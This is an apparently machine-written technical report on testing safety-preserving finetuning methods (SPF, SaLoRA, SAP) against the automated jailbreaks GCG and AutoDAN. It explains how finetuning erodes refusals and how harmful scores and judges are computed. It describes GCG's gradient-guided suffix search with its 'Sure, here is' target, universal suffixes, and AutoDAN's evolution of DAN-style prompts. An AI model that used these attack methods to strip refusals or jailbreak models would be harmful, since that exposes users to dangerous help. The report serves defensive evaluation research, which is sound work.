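# Testing safety-preserving finetuning against automated jailbreaks: harmful scores under GCG and AutoDAN

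## Why finetuning weakens refusals, and the methods that try to prevent it

Safety-preserving finetuning adapts a safety-trained language model to a new task while trying to keep its refusals of harmful requests intact. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for doing this since 2023. To test whether the refusals survive, they commonly use two automated jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to a harmful request, and AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm.

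### Alignment, finetuning and finetuning services

A language model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of uncurated text. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the model at the end of this stage as unable to follow instructions or to refuse them on safety grounds. Developers then align the model by training it on instructions with good answers, including harmful requests paired with refusals. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer the training. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in this way is called aligned. In a small replica of this process, Hsiung and colleagues found that a Llama-2-7B model trained only to follow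 instructions gave harmful answers to 63.3% of their test requests. Adding about 7,700 safety examples to the training data reduced this to 3.3%.

Finetuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples from one task, such as maths problems or dialogues with their summaries. Each example has a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user message u and the answer a that the model should learn to give. Training looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes those answers as probable as possible:

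minimise over Δθ: −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

This is standard finetuning, or SFT, and the formula has no term for refusals.

Companies sell finetuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, and the vendor trains a copy of its own model on it and gives the customer access to the result. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* documentation describes this as creating a new model from a given dataset. The customer never handles the weights, but Stanford HAI (2024) warned that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, because the customer's data still changes the model's parameters. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was restricting its self-serve finetuning platform, and its *Deprecations* page says that even active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already finetuned will run until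 OpenAI retires their base model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can still finetune it privately.

### What finetuning does to refusals

This line of research began in October 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Qi, Zeng and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on several kinds of data, then sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade before and after finetuning.

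| Finetuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful request-and-answer pairs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful request-and-answer pairs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions, benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions, benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Harmful finetuning trains a model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Using ten pairs cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took only five gradient steps on Llama-2. The finetuned models also answered harmful requests that were not in the training data. Benign finetuning weakened refusals much less, but it did so in every case that Qi and colleagues tried. The effect was larger at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes. After benign finetuning, the models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political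 campaigning more often than other harmful requests, a difference that an average over all categories hides.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Harmful data removed nearly all refusals, maths data weakened them slightly and database-code data considerably more, and longer training weakened refusals further in every case. The paper also introduces its own defence. Its models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the results confirm the pattern for small open models but not for the largest commercial ones.

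However, benign finetuning does not always weaken refusals. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, hardly changed the harmful score, the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a judge labels harmful. The paper favours a small learning rate partly because it keeps that score from rising, so the result may be due as much to the settings as to the data. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the score of a Llama-2 model fell from 30.9% to 29.8% after training on SST2, and to 27.3% after training on ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations. With 1,000 test requests, the SST2 drop is hard to distinguish from no change, but the larger ChatDoctor drop at least shows that SFT does not necessarily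 raise the score.

### Why it happens

Researchers have not settled on why finetuning weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on something new, or a built-in tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Later work has mostly looked at gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space along which that loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If a step that lowers the task loss also raises the loss on refusals, learning the task will weaken refusals.

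Wu and colleagues measured this conflict while finetuning Llama-2 on Alpaca. The direction that improved the task and the direction that made harmful answers more likely had a cosine similarity above 0.3 in many layers (1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated ones). Zhang and colleagues found a less steady conflict on Llama-3.1-8B. For maths and code, the similarity between the task gradient and the gradient for refusals fluctuated around zero and was often negative. Both groups found a conflict, but they used different models and data and defined the safety direction differently, so their results don't establish how large it is.

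Hsiung and colleagues studied the safety data used to align models before finetuning. They aligned models on 5,000 safety examples that were either very similar or very dissimilar to Alpaca in the model's internal representation, then finetuned them on Alpaca. The models aligned on similar data ended with a harmful score of 44.7%, compared with 39.7% for those aligned on dissimilar data. With only 1,000 examples, however, a random selection did worst (56.3%, against 48.3% and 45.3% for the other two). Similarity probably matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

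### Two places to attack

An attacker can target the training data or the prompts, and each kind of attack needs a different test. In a training-data attack, a customer of a finetuning service or the owner of an open-weight copy adds harmful examples to the dataset. A vendor can filter uploads, but Huang and colleagues found that one moderation model passed 7.71% of harmful examples and rejected 3.64% of harmless ones. Filtering also does not remove benign data that happens to weaken refusals.

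In a prompt-stage attack, the attacker leaves the trained model's weights unchanged and looks for a wording that the model will answer. The attacker need not be the customer who finetuned the model. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that finetunes an aligned model into a tutoring chatbot and trusts the original safety training to hold; any pupil could then probe the chatbot. GCG and AutoDAN are prompt-stage attacks. They are often run on models whose refusals finetuning has already weakened, by accident or on purpose, so a jailbreak result on such a model reflects both the damage from finetuning and the strength of the prompt.

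### Defences before, during and after finetuning

Huang and colleagues sort defences by when they act. One kind strengthens the model before the customer's data arrives. During alignment, Vaccine, an early example, adds the worst small disturbance it can find to the model's hidden states (the values passed from layer to layer) and trains the model to keep refusing despite it. This should help if finetuning disturbs the hidden states in a similar way.

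Another method, Lisa, changes the finetuning itself. It alternates between training on the customer's task and training on safety examples, with a penalty that stops the weights from drifting far in either phase. Antidote works after finetuning by identifying weights that contribute to harmful answers and setting them to zero. The vendor could also repeat the whole alignment after every job, but Huang and colleagues note that this costs too much and can spoil performance on the customer's task.

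Three methods with published tests directly relevant to this report all act during finetuning. Zhang and colleagues call theirs Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF). Safety-preserving finetuning is also the natural term for the whole field, but SPF always refers to their algorithm.

**SPF** edits the task gradient. At every step it computes the usual gradient from a batch of task examples and a safety gradient from one example, a generic suspicious question paired with a refusal. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, they do not conflict and SPF leaves the step unchanged. If it is negative, SPF arranges each gradient into matrices that match the model's weight matrices and takes a singular value decomposition of the safety gradient, which splits it into directions ordered by strength. It keeps the k strongest, with k around 10, as the columns of a matrix U, and removes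 the task gradient G's components along them, giving G − UUᵀG. Zhang and colleagues argue that ten directions are enough because the safety gradient is so concentrated. On Llama, the top ten held 85% of its energy (the sum of squared strengths), compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. They also prove that the edit slows task learning only slightly, but the proof assumes that the removed directions are random and independent of the task gradient, which fits poorly with their observation that the safety and task gradients conflict.

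**SaLoRA** (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) modifies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests with safe answers from the aligned model's internal features. After LoRA finetuning, the same classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% at each layer, and they concluded that the features behind refusals had moved. A classifier trained afresh might still have found them, so the features were not necessarily lost. SaLoRA therefore places a fixed matrix C after the correction. Li and colleagues pass about 300 harmful requests with safe answers through the aligned model, record the outputs WX of each layer, take the strongest directions U of those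 outputs, and set C = I − UUᵀ. C then removes the part of the correction that lies along these safety directions. Because this makes training harder, SaLoRA also starts A and B from values fitted to the task data. C doesn't change during finetuning, so its protection depends on how well those 300 examples cover the different forms harmful requests can take.

**SAP**, the safety-aware probing of Wu and colleagues, leaves the gradient and the weight matrices alone and disturbs the hidden states. It uses a small set of harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer, and works out at every step which small change of the weights, ΔW, would make the harmful answers more likely. It then adds a disturbance V to the hidden states of some middle layers and adjusts V, by a single gradient step, to increase

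L(W + ΔW, V) − L(W, V)

where L is the task loss. The difference is the price, in task performance, of moving in the harmful direction. With V in place the price is higher, and an ordinary update of the weights is less likely to go that way. V starts again from zero at the next step, and the finished model does not contain it. SAP works with full finetuning as well as with LoRA, at a higher cost per step than SFT. Its weak spot is probably the approximation: one small step for V, around one local estimate of what "harmful" means.

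All three methods estimate safety from harmful requests paired with refusals or safe answers, and none trains against GCG or AutoDAN. Any resistance to those jailbreaks is a by-product, so it needs to be measured.

### The three models in every test

Testing such a method requires three versions of the same model: the aligned model before finetuning, the model after SFT without the defence, and the model trained on the same task with the defence. Both Zhang et al. and Wu et al. report their results this way.

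A defended model's harmful score can mislead unless it is compared with the scores of both the aligned model and the plain SFT version. Suppose the defended model scores 25% and the SFT version 40%. The defence prevented nearly all of the increase if the aligned model scored 24%, but less than half of it if the aligned model scored 2%. On ChatDoctor, the aligned Llama-2 scored 30.9%, and plain SFT alone lowered this to 27.3%. Without the SFT score, a reader could credit a defence for bringing the score down to 27%. A defended model can also score below the aligned one, as both groups report for some tasks. In that case, the method has done more than preserve refusals and may have added new ones, perhaps to harmless requests as well.

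The SFT and defended versions should share the same task data, number of epochs, learning rate and batch size, since Qi and colleagues showed that such settings alone change how much finetuning weakens refusals. All three models should also get the same system prompt at test time. In the table above, GPT-3.5 Turbo starts at 1.8%, 5.5% or 4.5% before any finetuning, depending only on the system prompt.

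## How a harmful score is computed

An evaluator computes a harmful score in the same way for the aligned, SFT and defended models. The evaluator picks a set of harmful requests, generates one response to each, has a judge label every response as harmful or harmless, and takes the percentage labelled harmful:

HS = (100 / N) · Σᵢ J(xᵢ, yᵢ)

N is the number of requests, xᵢ is a request and yᵢ is the model's response to it. J is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 if it does not. The score depends heavily on the requests, the generation settings and the judge, and papers differ on all three.

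### Choosing the requests

Evaluators mostly take their requests from public datasets, and four are common. AdvBench, which was released with GCG, contains short instructions to do something plainly illegal or harmful. It pairs each instruction with the opening words of a compliant answer, which GCG uses as its target. HEx-PHI is the set of requests that Qi and colleagues used. BeaverTails is a much larger collection of questions and answers that people labeled for harm, and its creators trained a judge on it. HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing automated attacks, also has its own judge.

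Some requests are much easier to refuse than others. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that raises the probability of refusal words as the model starts its answer. Even without the defence, Llama-2-7b-chat refused every AdvBench request and 98% of the HEx-PHI requests. Other test questions are more ambiguous. Wu and colleagues give the example of a question about the different ways a car can be stolen, which probably comes from BeaverTails, since AdvBench contains instructions rather than questions. A worried car owner might well ask this, so a model that answers has not clearly failed, but Wu and colleagues' judge flagged the SFT model's answer.

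The test requests should also be absent from the data used to train the model or the defence. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, use separate parts of BeaverTails for safety training, harmful finetuning and testing. This prevents memorised answers, but the three parts share a style, so the test is easier than one with unfamiliar requests. Wu and colleagues took the safety data for SAP from a different dataset. However, in a side experiment on how fast the protection wears off, they finetuned models on AdvBench, which also supplies half of their test requests. The scores from that experiment may partly reflect requests the models had already seen.

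### Generating the responses

A chat model takes its input in a fixed template, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. The template usually has room for a system prompt, which Xu and colleagues warn can considerably change the results of both attacks and defences. Their Llama-2 model had a long one with instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while their Falcon model had none.

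One of the defences they tested adds a reminder to be responsible before and after the request. This reduced the success rate of GCG from 32% to 0% on Llama-2, and from 100% to 42% on Vicuna, a chat model with weaker safety training. The reminder also changes the text around the GCG suffix, so part of the fall may occur because the suffix no longer fits its surroundings. Either way, a reminder this short is enough to make a comparison between models with different system prompts unreliable.

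Decoding is the rule that turns the model's token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which makes a run nearly repeatable. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. In Xu and colleagues' tests of their defence on Vicuna, allowing less probable tokens into the sample raised the attack success rate slightly.

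The maximum response length also affects the harmful score. In 31 of 250 responses, a model with the proposed defence refused at first and then complied. If the evaluator had stopped generation after a sentence or two, the judge would have scored only the refusals.

### One name for two quantities

In the work on Vaccine, Lisa and Booster (an alignment-stage defence like Vaccine), the harmful score is a percentage, as defined above. Wu and colleagues and Ham and colleagues follow this usage. Xu and colleagues use the same name for the average grade GPT-4 gives the responses, from 1 for no harm to 5 for extreme harm. Zhang and colleagues also report a 1-to-5 grade when they test SPF. This grade is better called a "harmfulness rating", because a score of 2.5 is close to perfect as a percentage, but as an average rating it means the model gave a good deal of harmful help.

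An average rating also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If a quarter of the responses get a 5 and the rest get a 1, the average is 2. It is also 2 if every response gets a 2, but then no response is seriously harmful. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the percentage of responses rated 5.

Papers that report a harmfulness rating usually also report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response that counts as a success. If the attack delivers one prompt per request and the same judge labels the responses, ASR equals the harmful score under attack. The two differ when an attack gets several tries per request. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, an attack with three tries succeeds on about 27% of requests, although only 10% of the responses are harmful.

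The denominator can vary even within a paper. Xu and colleagues count successes over 50 AdvBench requests for GCG and AutoDAN, but over 154 prompts for 77 ready-made jailbreak templates, each used with two requests. The second figure is an average over templates, so an attacker who could try all 77 on one request would probably do much better.

### What the judges count as harmful

**Refusal-phrase matching** is the judge that takes the least compute. It searches the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts the response as safe if it finds one and as a successful attack otherwise. It checks for refusals rather than harm. The list of phrases needs adjusting to the model. Xu and colleagues added phrases for Vicuna, Guanaco and Dolphin and removed "Hello". Their list also contains "As an", so a harmful answer containing "As an example" would count as a refusal.

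Each phrase-matching result comes with a GPT-4 rating, so readers can see how often the two judges disagree. On undefended Vicuna, GCG had an ASR of 100% and an average rating of 4.70, while AutoDAN had 88% and 4.92. GCG therefore looks stronger by ASR and AutoDAN by rating. The AutoDAN figures also show that phrase matching missed harmful answers. It counted six of the 50 responses as refusals, but an average of 4.92 means the responses scored 246 points out of a possible 250, so GPT-4 must have given those six an average of at least 4.3.

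The same thing happened with GCG on Llama-2, where the ASR was 32% and the average rating was 2.48. Even if all 16 successes were rated 5, the average could reach 2.48 only if GPT-4 also rated at least three of the 34 supposed refusals as harmful to some degree.

Phrase matching also makes the opposite mistake, counting harmless responses as successes. Xu and colleagues ran a ready-made jailbreak called DeepInception on Llama-2, first without a defence and then with one that breaks words into smaller tokens. With the defence, the ASR rose from 10% to 40%, but the average rating fell slightly, from 1.18 to 1.16. An average of 1.16 means that at most 16% of responses had a grade of 2 or higher. GPT-4 therefore graded at least 60% of the responses that phrase matching counted as successes as harmless. The broken-up input probably led to muddled or off-topic replies that contained no refusal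 phrase. A GCG suffix, which is often a string of unrelated tokens, can have the same effect.

**A GPT judge** reads the whole response and grades it against written instructions, so it can recognise both an off-topic reply and a refusal that turns into compliance. Its grades depend on the instructions and the model version, so the evaluator should record both. Replacing GPT-4 with a smaller chat model to save money is risky. One defence that Xu and colleagues tested asks the model itself whether its output is harmful and blocks the output if the answer is yes. With Llama-2 in this role, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.38 to 1.31 out of 10. They take this as a sign that Llama-2 often misclassified harmless answers as harmful. When they used a safety-tuned Llama-2 to classify incoming requests, it often answered them instead.

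Beaver-Dam-7B, the moderation model from BeaverTails, sorts question-and-answer pairs into categories of harm such as property crime or drug abuse, and a response that falls into any category counts as harmful. The model is popular for comparing finetuning defences because it is free to run and does not change between tests. The examples from Wu and colleagues suggest that its labels depend on the subject of an answer as much as on how useful the answer is. For the question about stolen cars, one model produced a list that mostly restated what theft is, and another named locking the car as a method. Beaver-Dam-7B put both answers under property crime and incitement to violence. An evaluator who wants any such question refused would agree with these labels, but one who cares about practical help to criminals would probably call both answers harmless.

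**The HarmBench classifier** receives the requested behaviour and decides only whether the response carries it out. An off-topic or garbled reply should therefore count as a failed attack, even if it isn't a refusal. Partial answers are harder to judge because the classifier must answer yes or no. Evaluators should give this judge, and any other that reads the request, the original request instead of the full attack prompt. Otherwise, the judge also assesses the GCG suffix or the AutoDAN story.

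**StrongREJECT** gives a score between 0 and 1 that combines willingness to comply with how specific and relevant the answer is. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, chosen because they support harmful answers and matter little for other tasks. When they also disabled the model's refusals, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. Phrase matching would count that text as a complete success for the attacker, whereas StrongREJECT gives it a low score. The drawback for finetuning studies is that training can lower the score by damaging the model's general ability, even if the model refuses no more often than before.

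Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its labels with human labels, but the percentage of agreement alone can mislead. If 95 of 100 responses are refusals and the other five are harmful, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with people 95% of the time but misses every harmful response. Two rates are more useful. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

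These rates do not carry over well from one kind of text to another. Ham and colleagues measured how well several classifiers separate harmful from harmless prompts, using F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 89.7% on GCG prompts but only 9.3% on prompts from AutoDAN-Turbo, a later attack with a related name. OpenAI's moderation service scored 81.0% and 52.2% respectively. Both classifiers were labeling prompts, whereas a judge labels responses, so these scores don't directly measure the judges above. They are still a good reason to distrust any judge checked only on ordinary questions and answers.

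### Why levels differ between papers

Published harmful scores for lightly or never finetuned models range from almost nothing to nearly a third.

| | Wu and colleagues | Ham and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Finetuning before the test | none | 1,000 maths problems (GSM8K) | none |
| Requests, sent without an attack | 500 AdvBench, 500 BeaverTails | 1,000 BeaverTails | AdvBench |
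| Judge | BeaverTails moderation model | BeaverTails moderation model | refusal phrases |
| Responses counted as harmful | 30.9% | 2.2% | 0% |

Ham and colleagues' model had a harmful score after finetuning about one-fourteenth that of Wu and colleagues' model before finetuning. Both groups used the same judge, so the gap more likely comes from safety training. Ham and colleagues started from a model without safety training and trained it on 5,000 harmful BeaverTails requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests. Their test requests also came from BeaverTails, so the model had already been trained on thousands of similar requests, and its lower score may not mean it was fourteen times safer.

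More of this practice lowered the score after maths finetuning, from 4.9% with 1,000 safety-training examples to 3.3% with 5,000 and 2.2% with 10,000. Huang and colleagues describe a similar set-up in their survey. They trained an unaligned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 BeaverTails examples for 50 epochs, until the loss on refusals was almost zero, and scored it with the BeaverTails judge. Low scores are expected from this design, and they don't show that the model would refuse unfamiliar requests equally well.

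Wu and colleagues' 30.9% is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2 refused all AdvBench requests. If the model Wu and colleagues used did the same, all 309 of its flagged responses would have to come from the 500 BeaverTails questions, a rate of 62%. That rate seems high, though it is possible if many of the questions are ambiguous and the judge is strict.

They may also have used a different version of the model. They call it Llama2-7B, which is Meta's name for the version without chat training, although they describe all their models as aligned to some extent. The prompt format is another possible explanation. Their finetuning data use Alpaca's plain instruction format, while Xu and colleagues tested Llama-2 with its cautious system prompt.

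Wu and colleagues' other scores suggest a cause common to all their models. Before finetuning, Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 had similar scores of 30.9%, 32.3% and 34.3%, although in Xu and colleagues' tests Vicuna gave far more unsafe answers than Llama-2 (17% against 2% on HEx-PHI). No score in Wu and colleagues' experiments falls below 20%, even with their own defence. A good part of the test set probably consists of questions that most models answer, with answers that the judge nearly always flags.

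Harmful scores for the same method and configuration can differ even within a single paper. In several experiments, Ham and colleagues use a standard configuration in which Llama-3-8B is finetuned on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. SFT has a harmful score of 16.2% in one table and 19.5% in another. For Antidote the two values are 21.4% and 12.9%, the latter with a spread of 7.6 points between runs. A new defence that scores 15% could look better or worse than Antidote depending on the table used. To rank a new method against a published one, the evaluator therefore has to run both.

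### Correcting for the judge's errors

Judges make mistakes, and when true harm is rare, mistakes can make up most of the score. Let h be the true share of harmful responses. The judge flags a fraction TPR of them, and also a fraction FPR of the harmless rest:

observed rate = TPR · h + FPR · (1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and flags 8% of a model's responses. The true rate of harmful responses is then (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. Among 1,000 responses, about 35 are harmful, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 965 harmless ones, so 60% of its flags are wrong.

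At higher harmful scores, the judge's false positives and false negatives increasingly offset each other. If the same judge flags 40% of the responses, the true rate is about 41%. With these error rates, the judge overstates harm when the true rate is below one third and understates it when the true rate is above. The observed gap between two models is always smaller than the true gap, because it equals the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, here 0.85. A defence can therefore reduce harm somewhat more than the measured scores suggest.

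The formula also limits how high the false positive rate can be. As long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the observed rate cannot fall below the FPR, apart from sampling error. Ham and colleagues report harmful scores as low as 0.6%, so their judge must have flagged very few of the harmless responses in that test, most of which were presumably refusals. Wu and colleagues' lowest score is 20.4%, so their judge's FPR could be as high as about 20%. If it were that high and the TPR were 0.90, the aligned Llama-2's score of 30.9% would correspond to a true rate of about 16%, and its score of 22.6% after training with SAP on Alpaca would correspond to about 4%. The defence would then have reduced the rate of harmful responses by about three quarters, while the raw scores suggest about a quarter. These error rates are only assumptions, but they show how much an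 unknown FPR can matter.

To find the actual rates, people have to label some of the responses by hand, without seeing the judge's verdict or which model wrote them. When harm is rare, a purely random sample would contain too few harmful responses. A more efficient method is to draw one sample from the flagged responses and one from the unflagged ones. If a is the share of flagged responses that people call harmful, and b the same share for unflagged responses, then

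h = observed rate · a + (1 − observed rate) · b

In the example with 8% flagged, a would be 40% and b about 0.4%, which again gives 3.5%. Both shares are estimated from small samples, so the confidence interval for h should include their uncertainty.

The labels used to estimate the judge's error rates have to come from the same condition as the score being corrected. Suppose GCG makes a model produce many garbled replies, which raises the judge's FPR from 0.05 to 0.15. If the judge now flags 20% of responses, the old error rates give an estimated harmful rate of 18%, while the new ones give 7%. Error rates can also differ between the SFT and the defended model, for instance if one mostly refuses and the other mostly rambles. Each model therefore needs its own hand-labelled responses, both with and without the attack.

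## How GCG and AutoDAN search for a jailbreak

GCG and AutoDAN both add text to a harmful request and keep changing that text until the model seems likely to answer. They change the text in very different ways but measure progress the same way.

### The shared objective

Neither attack measures harm while it searches. Both measure how probable it is that the response opens with a chosen phrase, the target. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG and chose as the target a short agreement that repeats the request. For a bread recipe, it would be "Sure, here is a bread recipe". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, adopted the same objective. The search tries to

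minimise: L = −log p(target | request + added text)

The probability of the target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the target has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9. The whole target then has a probability of 35% and a loss of 1.1. If each token instead has a probability of 0.6, the whole target has a probability of 0.6% and a loss of 5.1. Greedy decoding would still produce the whole target, because each token is the most probable one at its position. The same added text can therefore succeed with greedy decoding but nearly always miss the target with sampling.

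Zou and colleagues considered two other targets. One was a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and the model may be unlikely to give the one chosen as the target. The other was only the first agreeing word, but the search could then find text that makes the model ignore the request and agree to something harmless. Repeating the request in the target makes this less likely. Even so, a low loss only means that the response will probably begin with the target, so a judge still has to read the rest.

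### Why the opening carries the rest of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. They took harmful answers and measured, at each token, the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the aligned and unaligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, which means that once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the unaligned one would.

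Forcing how a response begins can greatly lower or raise the rate of harmful responses. Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests. When Qi and colleagues made its responses begin with a refusal phrase, the share fell to 2.1–16.4%, depending on the phrase. In the opposite test, they started the aligned model's response with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The model then gave harmful responses to 42.1% of requests with five such tokens and 56.1% with 20.

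They attribute this to ordinary training, which does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a response that starts badly and needs correcting.

Qi and colleagues also tested the explanation by training Llama-2-7b-chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI. This supports their explanation, but GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, so either the new training was incomplete or the attack's success depends on more than the first tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a newer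 training method that suppresses harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the baseline and makes models more resistant to forced openings.

Finetuning damages the same part of the response. When Qi and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 100 harmful pairs, the first tokens of the harmful answers had by far the highest loss because the aligned model gave them very low probabilities. These tokens produced the largest gradients, so the model's predictions for them changed the most. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, and to 87.9% after six.

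To check that the early tokens were responsible, they repeated the finetuning with a penalty that mainly keeps the probabilities of the first five tokens near their original values. After training, 4.6% of responses were harmful, compared with 88.9% for SFT. The penalty also helped when the training data was benign dialogue summaries, reducing the share of harmful responses from 23.4% to 3.2%, though the summaries were slightly worse. On maths problems, the penalty lowered accuracy by more than four points and brought little benefit, since SFT had barely weakened refusals there.

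GCG and finetuning can both make a model more likely to begin its response by agreeing, GCG by changing the prompt and finetuning by changing the weights. If finetuning has already made an agreeing opening more probable, GCG probably starts from a lower loss and needs fewer steps. This would explain how a finetuned model can look safe on plain requests and still be easier to jailbreak than the aligned model.

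### One step of GCG

GCG appends a meaningless 20-token placeholder to the request and replaces one token per step. It needs the model's weights to choose each replacement.

Tokens are discrete, so the loss has no derivative with respect to a token itself. GCG instead represents each suffix token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. With one forward and one backward pass through the model, GCG can estimate how much swapping in each vocabulary token at each suffix position would lower the loss.

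The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and a token swap is a large one, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible swaps, and draws 512 of these at random. Each drawn swap produces a candidate, which is a copy of the current suffix with one token replaced. GCG then runs the model on all 512 candidates to get their exact losses, and the best candidate becomes the suffix for the next step. In the published algorithm, this happens even when the best candidate is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

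AutoPrompt, an older method, differs from GCG mainly in that it chooses one position first and draws all its candidates there. Zou and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-2-7b-chat with the same number of candidates and steps, and got a success rate of 45% with AutoPrompt and 56% with GCG.

A usual run is 500 steps. At 512 candidates per step, that is 256,000 candidate evaluations per request. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, timed a step on one A100 GPU at 4.8 seconds for Vicuna-7B and 9.2 seconds for Llama-2-7b-chat. A full run would take about 40 minutes per request on Vicuna and 77 on Llama-2, nearly all of it spent evaluating candidates. The two models are the same size, but Zhao and colleagues counted about twice as many arithmetic operations for Llama-2, so its inputs were probably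 longer, perhaps because of its system prompt.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the time per step on Llama-2 to 2.6 seconds by using a much smaller model, GPT-2, to screen the candidates first. The success rate rose from 69% to 81%, although the screening sometimes discards the best candidate. They suspect the added randomness helps the search. If so, a failed run of standard GCG is weak evidence that no working suffix exists.

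### A suffix for one request or for many

The procedure above produces a suffix for one request. Zou and colleagues also searched for universal suffixes, meant to work on any request. To find them, GCG sums the losses and gradients over several training requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones.

On Llama-2-7b-chat, a suffix made this way from 25 requests worked on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 new requests. Both rates are well above the 56% for suffixes made for individual requests, which is surprising because a suffix should be easier to find for one request than for many. One possible reason is the extra computation, since each step takes 12,800 evaluations instead of 512 when all 25 requests are included. Another is that a suffix that has to work on many requests can't rely on a quirk of one of them.

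A full universal run needs at most 6.4 million evaluations, while optimizing a separate suffix for each of 100 requests needs 25.6 million. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) calls the universal variant standard but computationally intensive. That is true of a single run, but over a large test set the universal variant can take less computation than individual suffixes. The evaluator has to report which variant was used and, for a universal suffix, keep the training requests out of the test set.

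Each model in the comparison also needs its own suffix. Reusing one made on the aligned model turns the test into a transfer attack, and a longer search doesn't necessarily make the suffix transfer better. Zou and colleagues took suffixes from different stages of a search and tested them on other models. The success rate rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the original models kept decreasing.

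### One generation of AutoDAN

AutoDAN changes whole sentences and words instead of single tokens. Its name refers to DAN, or "Do Anything Now", a family of hand-written jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. Liu and colleagues start with one such prompt, the seed, and have GPT-4 reword it repeatedly. These versions form the first population of a genetic algorithm, a search method that combines and varies the best solutions found so far.

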